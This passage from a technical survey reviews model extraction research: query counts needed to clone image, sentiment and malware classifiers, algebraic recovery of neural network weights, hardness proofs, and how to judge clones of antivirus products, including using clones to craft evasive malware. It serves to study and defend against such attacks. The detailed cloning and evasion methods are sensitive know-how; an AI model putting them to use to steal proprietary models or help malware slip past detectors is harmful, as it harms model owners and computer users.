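| Queries | Microsoft, plain | Microsoft, MixMatch | Amazon, plain | Amazon, MixMatch |
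|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 68.9% | 70.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| 512 | 73.8% | 75.0% | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| 1,024 | 77.4% | 78.7% | 53.8% | 59.2% |
| 2,048 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 4,096 | 81.4% | 82.5% | not measured | not measured |
| 8,192 | 83.3% | 83.9% | not measured | not measured |

The clone of Microsoft's service started well but improved slowly. Its disagreement fell from 31.1% at 256 queries to 16.7% at 8,192, so b is about 0.18. At that rate, halving the disagreement takes about 48 times as many queries, compared with about four times for plain training on CIFAR-10. The fit predicts 84.4% agreement at 12,224 queries, which use every photograph in the collection, and Liang and colleagues measured 84.35%. Extended further, it predicts 90% agreement at about 145,000 queries, but nobody has checked this because it would take twelve times as many photographs as the collection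 contains.

The service also makes a large difference. When Liang and colleagues sent the same photographs to both companies, 8,192 queries gave 83.2% agreement with Microsoft's service and 61.7% with Amazon's. One likely reason is that Amazon sorts faces into eight classes, while the photo collection and most other services use seven.

MixMatch added only about one point of agreement against Microsoft's service, far less than on CIFAR-10. But agreement with Microsoft's service rose so slowly with more queries that plain training would have needed roughly 3,000 to match MixMatch's result at 2,048. Against Amazon's service, MixMatch added 8.3 points at 256 queries and 2.7 at 2,048.

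Jagielski and colleagues used WideResNet-28-2, a network much deeper than one layer, so Liang and colleagues are mistaken in suggesting that the earlier gains were larger partly because of a one-layer network. Liang and colleagues also suggest that commercial targets are more complex, which may still be true. The supply of unlabelled pictures could also have contributed. Jagielski and colleagues gave MixMatch nearly the whole training set to guess labels for, while Liang and colleagues paired each queried batch with an unlabelled batch of the same size. If Liang and colleagues drew no other unlabelled pictures, their clone had far less to learn from.

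Active learning mostly did worse. The method that Liang and colleagues tested groups the unlabelled photographs by how the current clone represents them, then queries the most central one in each group. With one collection of photographs, it lowered agreement with Microsoft's service at every budget, by between 0.3 and 1.4 points. With another, it lowered agreement slightly at 1,024 and 2,048 queries but raised it by 0.8 points at 8,192. The researchers attribute the poor results to the early clone, which represents faces too crudely for the method to select useful queries. By the time the clone has improved, most of the query budget has been used.

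### Inputs that resemble the target's data

The copier's choice of inputs can matter more than any of these training methods. The table compares the three image sources that Oliynyk and colleagues used. The clone design is the same in each case, and the target is the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. CINIC-10 is a harder dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| Query pictures | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
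|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.5% | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Generated | 66.3% | 73.4% | 77.3% |

Querying with 1,000 pictures like the target's own produced higher agreement than 45,000 generated ones. With generated pictures, agreement can fall as the number of queries grows. Against the pretrained target, it fell from 72.1% at 5,000 queries to 69.2% at 20,000, then rose to 74.0% at 45,000.

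Moshruba and Parsa's 2026 label-only attacks show how much extraction depends on real inputs when the task is hard. With handwritten digits, agreement was about 72% after the 100 real pictures and 90% after 800 queries, but the two best methods needed 102,400 queries to reach their final 96% and 98%. On CIFAR-10, 102,400 queries produced only 23% to 31% agreement. Jagielski and colleagues had reached 53.6% with 250 real photographs, although they had access to scores as well as labels and attacked a different target.

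In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the value of good inputs from the value of a clever attack. They gave copiers different shares of a CIFAR-10 target's training data and measured task accuracy. The target was 95.5% accurate. With no other queries, a clone was 79.2% accurate when the copier had a tenth of the data and 92.1% accurate when the copier had half. Adding other queries, such as unrelated photographs or random images, improved accuracy by up to 50% for copiers with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for those with half.

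In a further test, Shafran and colleagues changed the target to give plausible but false answers to inputs unlike its training data. The extra queries then lost most of their value, and some clones did worse than they would have without them. Copiers couldn't easily avoid the false answers, because telling useful inputs from useless ones requires knowing about the target's data.

This is good evidence that a query budget means little without a description of the inputs. The researchers also claim more broadly that the threat from extraction is often exaggerated, because the target only supplies labels a copier could buy elsewhere, but this applies only to some purposes. They estimate that human labels for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would cost about $2,400, so an attack that needs 20 million queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. But human labels can't reveal the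 target's mistakes, so someone looking for those still has to query it.

Someone copying a security classifier may easily gather realistic inputs, since spam and ordinary email are plentiful. It is harder to match the mix of inputs the target receives, including the rare kinds.

### Pretraining, scores and repeated queries

A copier can also save queries by starting from a network that has already learned relevant features. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first trained their clone on unlabelled pictures to recognise when two altered images came from the same original. On CIFAR-10, this clone reached 71.8% agreement after 1,000 queries, compared with 35.4% for one that had no pretraining and used random inputs. The better clone also chose its own queries, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. However, two other clones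 that chose queries the same way after a weaker kind of pretraining reached only about 38%.

Pretraining raised agreement even when the unlabelled pictures showed things outside the target's classes. For a second target, Zhao and colleagues pretrained on pictures of things such as chickens and snakes, and agreement after 4,000 queries rose from 41.3% to 81.9%.

The benefit of pretraining varies greatly by task. Liang and colleagues found that pretraining one language model raised its agreement with Amazon's commercial sentiment analysis service from 36.4% to 84.5%. Pretraining on public pictures helped only slightly with recognizing emotions in faces. The size and design of the clone mattered less in their tests, although one old design did clearly worse.

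Scores also shift the curve, but less when the inputs resemble the target's training data. Shafran and colleagues found that clones trained on the target's scores, on its hard labels and on the true labels were almost equally accurate when the inputs came from that training data. Scores helped somewhat when the copier had little of that data and used very different inputs. This may partly explain why the image papers that compared scores with hard labels all found scores more useful, since many of their copiers used unrelated pictures. However, Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy, and scores may improve agreement more.

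Active learning helped more in the experiments of Oliynyk and colleagues than against commercial services, at least with generated pictures. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries, its effect on agreement ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 3.1. At 10,000, it raised agreement by 3.3 to 5.2 points against all three targets. Against two of them, 10,000 selected pictures produced higher agreement than all 45,000 used without selection. Apparently, a clone must be trained on a few thousand answers before it can be used to select the most informative inputs. With pictures like the target's own, the best selection method at each budget added less than two points.

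Noise in the answers raises the number of queries needed in a different way. When Moshruba and Parsa attacked their randomised digit classifier, one method's agreement peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries, then declined in two of three runs. Asking each question five times and keeping the most common answer prevented the decline, but took five times as many queries per label. It did not raise the final agreement, but the transfer rate for attacks aimed at a chosen wrong answer rose from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as against the conventional network.

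### Comparing query counts between papers

The same query budget can produce very different clones because so many factors affect the result. Each clone below was made by querying a CIFAR-10 classifier 1,000 times with pictures of the kind the classifier was trained on.

| Clone | Agreement after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Random inputs, no pretraining (Zhao and colleagues) | 35.4% |
| SimpleNet, trained from scratch on hard labels (Oliynyk and colleagues) | 51.0% |
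| Pretrained on unlabelled pictures (Zhao and colleagues) | 71.8% |
| Plain training on scores (Jagielski and colleagues) | 74.0% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, hard labels (Oliynyk and colleagues) | 82.5% |
| MixMatch, scores (Jagielski and colleagues) | 91.4% |

The targets and clones also differed, so the table doesn't rank the methods. It does show that "1,000 queries" doesn't measure difficulty, even for a single well-known task.

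In their review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks into 24 scenarios by the copier's data, the form of the target's answers, and what the copier knows about the target's design. They recommend comparing papers only within a scenario, but a quarter of the scenarios had no papers and none had more than 11. They also recommend dividing the number of queries by the size of the target's training set. The 4,000 queries in Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment come to 0.08 per training image, while data-free attacks that make millions of queries often use more than 100 per image.

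A paper's stated budget can overstate the queries needed, because it is the most the attack could use and the clone may have stopped improving earlier. In *DeepTracer* (2025), for example, the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 clone levelled off beyond a million queries. The stated count can also be too low, because papers often leave out the queries used to tune the clone, which the review says should count. By that standard, the 1,000-query clones in the team's own experiments appear to have used about 6,000 queries, because the researchers tuned them on another 5,000 pictures.

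Results for image models may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested four ways of copying a language model with budgets of up to 10,000 queries. For three of the four, agreement with the original fell at larger budgets, so a power law fitted to the results at smaller budgets would have wrongly predicted a rise.

An owner can avoid most of these problems by measuring the curve on their own target, where queries are free. They can train clones at budgets such as 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 queries, with several runs at each to show the random variation. The inputs should be ones an outsider could realistically collect, and the clones should include a pretrained one and one that uses unlabelled data, since a serious copier would try both. The owner can then fit the curve without the largest budget and check how well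 it predicts the agreement measured there. If the prediction is off by several points at 8,000 queries, an estimate for 100,000 queries isn't worth making.

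## When exact copying is impossible, and when it is cheap

A clone trained on a target's answers almost never agrees with the target completely, partly because training involves chance. A neural network starts with random weights, which are adjusted after each small batch of examples, and the batches come in random order. Many different networks fit the same answers about equally well, and these random choices determine which one the copier gets.

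Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes. They assumed the copier knew exactly how the owner had trained the target. In some runs, the copier also reused the target's starting weights, its batch order, or both. They repeated each run ten times. The adversarial pictures in the table are test pictures altered slightly to mislead the target.

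| Randomness shared with the target | Test pictures | Adversarial pictures | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Batch order | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Both | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Fixing everything the copier could control raised agreement on test pictures by only 0.3 points. The remaining randomness came from the graphics processor, which can add the same numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. Training amplifies these rounding differences. Sharing both kinds of randomness raised agreement more on the other inputs, but about a quarter of the adversarial pictures and a third of the random inputs still got different labels.

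Jagielski and colleagues describe these figures in one place as agreement with the target and in another as agreement among the ten clones. If two clones disagree 6.6% of the time, then by the triangle inequality they disagree with the target at least 3.3% of the time on average, so an average clone can agree with the target at most 96.7% of the time, rather than 93.4%.

An owner can use the same calculation to estimate a ceiling by training two clones on the same answers with different random choices and measuring how often they disagree. The two clones' average agreement with the target can't exceed 100% minus half their disagreement rate, although a vote among several clones might do better.

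Clones can exceed 93.4%. Elsewhere in the same paper, a clone trained on Fashion-MNIST reached 95%, and in 2026 Moshruba and Parsa reached 98.4% on handwritten digits, an easier task. The disagreement also falls mostly on unusual pictures. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test pictures by how typical they were of their class. By two of their measures, nearly all of 90 trained clones gave the same labels to roughly the most typical half. This agreement is of little help in finding the target's mistakes, which probably fall on the unusual pictures too.

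Training a clone to match the target's gradients as well as its scores can raise agreement. The gradient at an input lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes, so it describes how the target behaves near that input. Gradient matching penalises the clone during training when its gradient differs from the target's. In preliminary tests by Jagielski and colleagues, it raised agreement on Fashion-MNIST from 95% to 96.5%, removing almost a third of the disagreement. But few services return gradients, and estimating one from scores takes about one extra query per feature, or 784 for each Fashion-MNIST picture.

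### Networks built to resist copying

Jagielski and colleagues proved that copying one family of small networks exactly takes on the order of p^k queries in the worst case, whatever method the copier uses and even when the target returns exact scores. Here p is the number of values a feature can take, such as 256 for the brightness of a pixel, and k is a number of features that the network's designer picks.

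Each network in the family outputs zero everywhere except inside one small box, which confines each of the k features to one of p narrow ranges. There are p^k possible boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out only the box it landed in. An unlucky copier has to try nearly all of them. When p is 256, that takes 16.8 million queries for k = 3, and for k = 8 it would take more than 580,000 years at a million queries a second.

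The construction uses ReLU units, the building blocks of many neural networks. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Three of them can produce a bump that is zero outside a chosen interval from a to b:

ReLU(x − a) − 2 × ReLU(x − (a + b)/2) + ReLU(x − b)

The network scales k bumps, one per feature, to a height of 1, adds them up and subtracts k − 1. The result can be positive only inside the box. The published proof scales the bumps to a height of 1/2, which would make the output zero everywhere when k is 2 or more, but doubling their height fixes the proof.

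A copier who obtained an exact copy might also be unable to confirm it. Jagielski and colleagues proved that testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with access to all the weights of both. A test that was fast in every case would therefore provide a fast way to solve a large class of problems for which none is known.

Their proof turns a number puzzle into a pair of networks. The puzzle is to decide whether any of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. One network always outputs zero. The other takes a string of 0s and 1s that marks the selected numbers, adds those numbers, and outputs a nonzero value only if the sum equals the total. With the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and a total of 14, the networks differ on one of the eight possible inputs, the one that selects 5 and 9. With a total of 13, no selection works, so the networks are equivalent. A person can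 check eight inputs by hand, but a list of 100 numbers has 2^100 possible inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues also cite a proof that deep networks with random weights are hard to learn. Methods that use only noisy averages over the data, including ordinary training, need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

These results show that some networks are hard to copy, but not that an ordinary spam filter is, since owners don't normally build filters out of hidden boxes or leave the weights random. The box networks are also easy to copy if the clone doesn't have to be exactly equivalent. With p = 256 and k = 3, a clone that always outputs zero is wrong on only one in 16.8 million evenly spread inputs. That gap would matter if someone had planted a hidden trigger in a malware scanner to let one kind of file through, because a random test would almost certainly miss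 the trigger. NP-hardness limits what anyone can prove about equivalence, but it doesn't make it harder to estimate agreement from a sample.

### Solving for a linear model

Logistic regression is the opposite case, because d + 1 suitable queries with exact scores are enough to copy a model with d features. For two features, the score is s = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β), and the copier can undo σ by calculating ln(s/(1 − s)). Suppose three queries return these scores:

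| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score s | ln(s/(1 − s)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ + β = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0474 | −3 | w₂ + β = −3 |

The weights are therefore w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −2, and the decision boundary is the line 2x₁ − 2x₂ = 1. The copier can now calculate the target's answer to any input. The three queries are enough because their points don't lie on one line. Querying (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) instead would reveal w₁ + w₂ but neither weight separately.

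Rounding the scores to two decimals barely moves the boundary here. The copier would see 0.27, 0.73 and 0.05, and would calculate w₁ = 1.99, w₂ = −1.95 and β = −0.99. But a score that rounds to 0.00 or 1.00 is useless because the logarithm then has no finite value, so the copier needs inputs whose scores are not too close to 0 or 1.

With hard labels, the copier can take two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the interval between them by querying its midpoint. Twenty queries locate a point on the boundary to within a millionth of the starting distance. Two such points determine the line in this example, and d suitable points determine the boundary for d features. The total is roughly 20 × d queries, which is still a small number for most linear filters.

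### Calculating a neural network's weights

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so similar algebra works on it. As an input moves along a straight line, the target's raw output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, which creates a kink in the graph of the output. The copier can find a kink efficiently by calculating where two straight stretches would meet and checking that point with a query.

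The kink reveals the weights of the unit that switched. Suppose that unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and the network multiplies the result by 3. The slope then changes by 6 in the x₁ direction and by 3 in the x₂ direction, so the x₁ weight is twice the size of the x₂ weight. When both features increase equally, the slope changes by 3 rather than 9, so the weights have opposite signs. The copier still can't distinguish (2, −1) from (−2, 1), because the kink alone doesn't show on which side the unit is active. A few queries elsewhere determine the side. Once the copier knows every unit in the only hidden layer, it can find the output layer by solving a set of linear equations.

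Jagielski and colleagues used this method on digit classifiers with one hidden layer and between 12,500 and 100,000 parameters. It took between 150,000 and 1.2 million queries, about 12 per parameter. Copies of networks with up to 50,000 parameters matched the target on all 10,000 test digits. Copies of the largest network differed from it on an average of two digits.

However, the method is fragile, because a single wrong weight also makes the unit's constant wrong, which affects every input. About one in 10,000 measurements went wrong, and one copy agreed with its target on only 80% of inputs as a result. The researchers raised agreement to 99.75% by keeping the calculated first-layer weights and using ordinary training to correct the constants and fit the output layer. The same combination reached 99.31% agreement on a network of 400,000 parameters. The transfer rate was 100% for all the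 copies they tested, so near-exact copies are useful for preparing evasion attacks.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the idea to several hidden layers. They compared copying a network to working out a cipher's key from chosen inputs when the cipher's structure is public. After recovering the first layer, the copier can calculate its effect on any input and attack the second layer in the same way. For a network with about 100,000 parameters and one hidden layer, the attack used 3 million queries and took under an hour. The copy's output was never off by more than about 0.00000003. By their measurements, the earlier method could be off by as much as 34 on a network of the same design, so its copy was not equivalent to the original despite near-perfect agreement on test digits.

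For these attacks to work, the copier must know the number and size of the layers, be able to send any list of numbers as an input, and receive the raw output to 64-bit precision. Small changes can break them. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, stopped the 2020 attack by rounding outputs to the nearest 2^(−31), about 0.0000000005, with no visible effect on users. As their title suggests, they don't consider rounding a complete defense.

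### Deeper networks and hard labels

Researchers have since removed several of these requirements, though only for small networks. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) used exact outputs to copy two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight units. The attacks took about 300 million and 930 million queries and recovered over 99.6% of the weights that could affect the output. But about a quarter of inputs relied on at least one missing weight, so the share of weights recovered is a poor measure of success. With 16 units per layer, the attack stalled at the seventh layer. The researchers say that rounding errors, which build up from layer to layer, are now the main obstacle.

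With hard labels, the copier can't see the output's slope and has to follow the decision boundary instead. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at bends, where a unit switches on or off. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) gives a method whose running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the network. However, its tests on trained networks used some values read directly from inside the target.

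Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, then found an exception. A single unit that is almost always active can block the attack, and observing it switch between active and inactive becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. They proposed working out such a unit's weights from the layer after it.

Another demanding step was working out which side of a bend a unit is active on. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes a way to do this without trying every combination. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* describes another that needs no extra queries. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers, this second method gave the correct side for 506 of 510 units, compared with 337 for the older method on the same data.

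The same paper reports complete label-only attacks on trained networks, which took 5.3 billion queries for four hidden layers and 106 billion for six. The copies agreed with their targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. Agreement on noise is usually weak evidence, but the recovered hidden-layer weights also matched the real ones to within 0.00001. The weakest copy probably differed on 1.5% of inputs because of numerical error, since the attack had recovered every unit.

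Other work has widened the range of targets. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, used hard labels to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Convolutional layers apply the same few weights to every part of a picture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, showed that a copier can work out the design of such layers during the attack. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended extraction to networks with smooth units, some of which proved easier to copy than ReLU units. Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, extended it to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

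The last column of this table applies VirusTotal's free limit of 500 queries a day to the main results.

| Attack | Part of the target copied | Answers | Queries | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | One hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | Exact scores | 1.2 million | 7 years |
| Carlini and colleagues | One hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | Exact scores | 3 million | 16 years |
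| Liu and colleagues | Eight hidden layers of 8 units, digits | Exact scores | 300 million | 1,600 years |
| Chen and colleagues | Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | Hard labels | 2.1 billion | 11,000 years |
| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* | Four hidden layers of 16 units | Hard labels | 5.3 billion | 29,000 years |

### When to aim for 100%

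Aiming for an exact copy makes sense when the target is a linear model. At 500 queries a day, a copier could solve a logistic regression with 1,000 features in just over two days from scores, or in about 40 days from hard labels. The owner of such a model should assume that an exact copy is possible and plan for it. Hiding the scores delays the copier by a few weeks at that rate, and by much less if the copier has many accounts.

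A small neural network can be copied exactly, but only if the service returns exact scores and accepts any input. Even then, copying a network with one hidden layer and 12,500 parameters would take about 300 days at the same rate. This may be worthwhile for someone who needs the target's internal calculations. For most other purposes, a trained clone is close enough and takes far less effort.

For larger networks, only approximate copying is practical. ResNet-34, the image network that Oliynyk and colleagues cloned, has about 21 million parameters. Calculating them at 12 queries per parameter would take some 250 million queries, and nobody has shown that the method works on a network that deep. A clone trained on the answers to 10,000 queries reached 90.5% agreement. The copier has to choose an agreement level that suits the purpose and check whether random variation between training runs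 puts it out of reach. If two clones trained on the same answers agree on only 94% of inputs, their average agreement with the target is at most 97%. If the purpose needs 99%, the copier would need more informative queries or a different training method.

Even linear security classifiers can be harder to copy, because the copier usually has to send a real email or program, from which the filter calculates the features. To solve the equations, the copier needs files whose feature values are known and varied enough, and some combinations of values may not correspond to any working program.

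## Judging a clone of a security classifier

Overall agreement is a poor way to judge a clone of a security classifier because most of the classifier's inputs are harmless. The email security company Proofpoint analyses billions of emails a day and identifies millions as malicious, or very roughly one in a thousand, according to *Life and DEaTH building detection forensics and intelligence at scale*, a paper by its staff.

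Suppose 1% of files are malicious, and the target catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 files, it flags 950 malicious ones and 99 harmless ones. A useless clone that labels every file harmless would disagree with the target only on those 1,049 files, so its agreement would be 98.95%.

A much better clone can even score lower:

| | Clone that flags nothing | Clone that flags 1,750 files |
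|---|---|---|
| Target's 1,049 flags that the clone repeats | 0 | 850 |
| Files that only the clone flags | 0 | 900 |
| Overall agreement | 98.95% | 98.90% |

### Agreement per class

The simplest remedy is to measure agreement separately for the files the target flags and the files it passes, which does not require the true labels. The clone that flags nothing agrees with the target on 0% of the first group and 100% of the second. The other clone agrees on 81% and 99.1%. It also helps to measure how many of the files a clone flags are also flagged by the target, which for the other clone is 850 of 1,750, or 49%.

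Splitting agreement by the true label takes more work but also covers the malware that the target misses. The clone that flags nothing agrees with the target on 5% of malicious files (the 50 that the target misses) and on 99.9% of harmless ones.

These two figures give the overall agreement for any mix of files. If a share m of the files is malicious, and the clone agrees with the target on a share A of the malicious files and a share B of the harmless ones, then:

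overall agreement = m × A + (1 − m) × B

The useless clone scores 98.95% when 1% of the files are malware and 52.45% when half are. A balanced test set therefore exposes such a clone, but its agreement figure doesn't apply to real traffic. The tester can measure A and B on a set with plenty of malware, then use them to calculate the overall figure for the real mix. A random sample of 3,000 files from real traffic would include only about 30 malicious ones, so the sampling error on A would be large.

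### Agreement at a fixed false-positive rate

Most classifiers calculate a score internally and flag a file when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also causes more false alarms. Two clones may therefore agree with the original classifier at different rates just because their thresholds differ.

To compare clones fairly, the tester sets each clone's threshold so that they all flag the same share of harmless files (the false-positive rate), then measures each clone's agreement with the target. A copier can set these thresholds using their own harmless files, without querying the target.

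The clone's false-positive rate should be close to the target's. In the example above, a clone with a rate of 1% would raise 990 false alarms, more than the number of malicious files the target catches. At 0.1%, it would raise 99.

### Copies of malware classifiers and antivirus products

Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, measured agreement this way for seven targets. Three were stand-alone classifiers that anyone can download. One of these, a set of decision trees trained on 600,000 files, comes with Ember, a public collection of features from Windows programs. The other two, a set of trees and a neural network, come with Sorel, a collection of 20 million files. The remaining four targets were commercial antivirus products for home users, called AV1 to AV4 in the paper. Rigaki and Garcia used only hard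 labels from all seven targets.

For each stand-alone target, the copier could choose queries from about 200,000 files that the target had not trained on. Antivirus products take whole programs as input rather than lists of features, so the researchers assembled 140,288 programs for querying and 42,612 for testing.

They tried four designs of clone:

- a plain neural network
- a set of decision trees
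- a network that receives each file's true label as an extra input
- a plain network that also trains on a public collection of labelled files, with 80% of the weight on the target's answers and 20% on the public labels

The network that receives true labels can't serve as a malware detector, because it needs a file's true label as an input. Malware writers already know the labels of their own files, so the design still makes sense for studying a target.

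The table shows the best clone of each target. The false-positive rate was 1% for Ember and the antivirus products, 0.2% for the Sorel trees and 0.6% for the Sorel network.

| Target | Malware in test set | Query budget | Best agreement | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember trees | 50% | 25,000 | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Sorel trees | 61% | 25,000 | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Sorel network | 61% | 25,000 | 98.9% | 98.7% |
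| AV1 | 72% | 4,000 | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| AV2 | 72% | 4,000 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| AV3 | 72% | 4,000 | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| AV4 | 72% | 4,000 | 96.9% | 96.9% |

The network that receives true labels was always the best clone of the stand-alone targets, while the one with extra public data was the best clone of the antivirus products.

Rigaki and Garcia summarize these results as up to 99% agreement using less than 4% of the original training data, and up to 99% agreement with antivirus products using under 4,000 queries. The full budget of 25,000 queries is slightly over 4% of Ember's 600,000 training files, but the best design stopped improving at about 13,000 queries, or 2.2%. For the Sorel targets, 13,000 queries are less than 0.1% of the training files. The budgets include queries used to validate the clone during training, but not those used for the final test.

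The query budgets also don't include the public data. Without it, the best agreement with AV1, AV3 and AV4 was between 90% and 93%, although agreement with AV2 still reached 98.4%. To reach about 97% or more against AV1, AV3 and AV4, a copier needed a large collection of labelled files as well as the 4,000 queries. Such collections are free to download, so a copier could realistically have one.

Active learning helped more than it did with most image classifiers. For the Ember target, a decision-tree clone reached 90.8% agreement with 25,000 random queries and 97.3% with active learning. Training on all 200,000 available files gave 95.9%.

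Query limits also work differently for antivirus software, because it runs on the customer's own computer. Rigaki and Garcia ran the products in virtual machines with no internet connection, so the vendor could not count or limit their queries. The number of programs they had collected limited their query budget.

### How much of the agreement came from copying

The last column of the table gives the agreement that a perfect malware detector would reach without querying the target. Such a detector would match the target wherever the target is right. The clones of AV1, AV2 and AV3 fell short of that figure, and the clone of AV4 equalled it.

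With two classes, it is possible to work out how many of the target's mistakes a clone repeats. Let t be the target's error rate, c the clone's error rate, and s the share of files that both get wrong. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is d = (t − s) + (c − s), which gives:

s = (t + c − d) / 2

AV1 was wrong on 1.80% of the test files, its best clone was wrong on 0.89%, and they disagreed on 2.63%. So s, the share of files both got wrong, is 0.03%, and the clone repeated about 2% of AV1's mistakes. If their mistakes had been independent, it would have repeated about 1%. The table applies the same calculation to other clones.

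| Target | Clone | Agreement | Target's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ember trees | Decision trees | 97.3% | 73% |
| Ember trees | Network given true labels | 97.8% | 47% |
| Sorel trees | Decision trees | 98.9% | 86% |
| Sorel trees | Network given true labels | 99.1% | 53% |
| AV1 | Network with public data | 97.4% | 2% |
| AV3 | Network with public data | 98.6% | 16% |
| AV4 | Network with public data | 96.9% | 33% |

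AV2 is missing because its published figures are inconsistent. With accuracies of 99.15% for the clone and 99.94% for the product, the two could disagree on at most 0.91% of files, but the reported disagreement is 1.00%.

For both stand-alone targets in the table, the clone with the higher agreement repeated fewer of the target's mistakes. Much of the agreement of the network given true labels came from those labels, while the decision trees had to learn the target's behaviour from its answers. The clone of AV1 detects malware accurately but is not a close copy of AV1.

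One likely reason is that a copier has few mistakes to learn from when the target is accurate. Only about 135 of 4,000 random queries to AV1 would have returned a wrong answer. Rigaki and Garcia also point out that antivirus products use signatures (patterns that identify known malware) and hand-written rules, which the clone's features may not capture.

The opposite happened when the researchers attacked the Sorel targets with files from Ember, which those targets classified badly. The false-positive rate of the Sorel trees rose to 8% and their accuracy fell to 91.2%. A clone made of decision trees agreed with them on 96.3% of files, down from 98.9%, but it repeated 91% of their mistakes. The researchers attribute the lower agreement to having the wrong data. For someone who wants to copy the target's errors, though, this clone was slightly better than the earlier one, at least on that kind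 of file.

The AV1 clone also shows how much the mix of files in the test set matters. At a 1% false-positive rate, it agreed with AV1 on 99% of harmless test files, none of which AV1 flagged, and on about 96.7% of malicious ones. If only 1% of files were malicious, its overall agreement would be 98.98%, slightly lower than the 99.03% for a clone that flagged nothing.

Earlier work has the same weakness. Ali and Eshete (2020), in *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, copied two malware classifiers from hard labels. They converted each program to an image and retrained an existing image classifier on the images, so they didn't have to guess which features the target used. They also used entirely separate sets of files to train the target, train the clone and compare the two, which removes one common source of inflated results.

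The first target was a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Its clone was 92% accurate and agreed with it on nearly 90% of files. The second target, a set of decision trees supplied with Ember, was 97.8% accurate. Its clone was 91% accurate and agreed with it on 90% of files. Two unrelated detectors with those accuracies would agree on about 89% of files, so the second result is weak evidence of copying. Ali and Eshete trained on the target's answers without correcting its mistakes, which is the right choice for a faithful copy, but the rounded figures are too coarse to show how many mistakes the clone copied.

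### Agreement and evasion

Rigaki and Garcia then tested whether their clones helped malware get past the targets. They used two published methods, one fast and one slow, that automatically alter malicious programs without changing what they do. They ran each method against the clones and measured how many of the altered programs the real targets still detected.

AV1 detected 89% of the programs before they were altered. The next table shows its detection rate after they were altered using the best clone of each design.

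| Clone of AV1 | Agreement | Detected, fast method | Detected, slow method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 78.6% | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| Decision trees | 90.6% | 82.8% | 55.8% |
| Network given true labels | 92.4% | 82.4% | 55.6% |
| Network with public data | 97.4% | 79.5% | 56.2% |

Raising agreement from 79% to 97% lowered the detection rate by 3 points with one method and about 1 point with the other. The differences were equally small for clones of the other products. Closer clones helped more against the stand-alone targets, where the best design evaded the two tree-based classifiers in 35% to 70% of cases. But against the Sorel network, clones with about 99% agreement produced few evasive programs with the fast method. Rigaki and Garcia conclude that high agreement alone can't guarantee successful evasion. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11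 antivirus products, likewise argues that high agreement doesn't necessarily mean a clone has recovered the fine detail of the decision boundary.

The copier may not have needed to query the antivirus products. The three public classifiers, which weren't trained on the products' answers, worked about as well as the clones in the same tests. Rigaki and Garcia still prefer clones because a fixed public model will fall behind as malware changes, but their experiment didn't test this. The programs also came from files that overlapped with Ember's test set, which may have favoured the public models.

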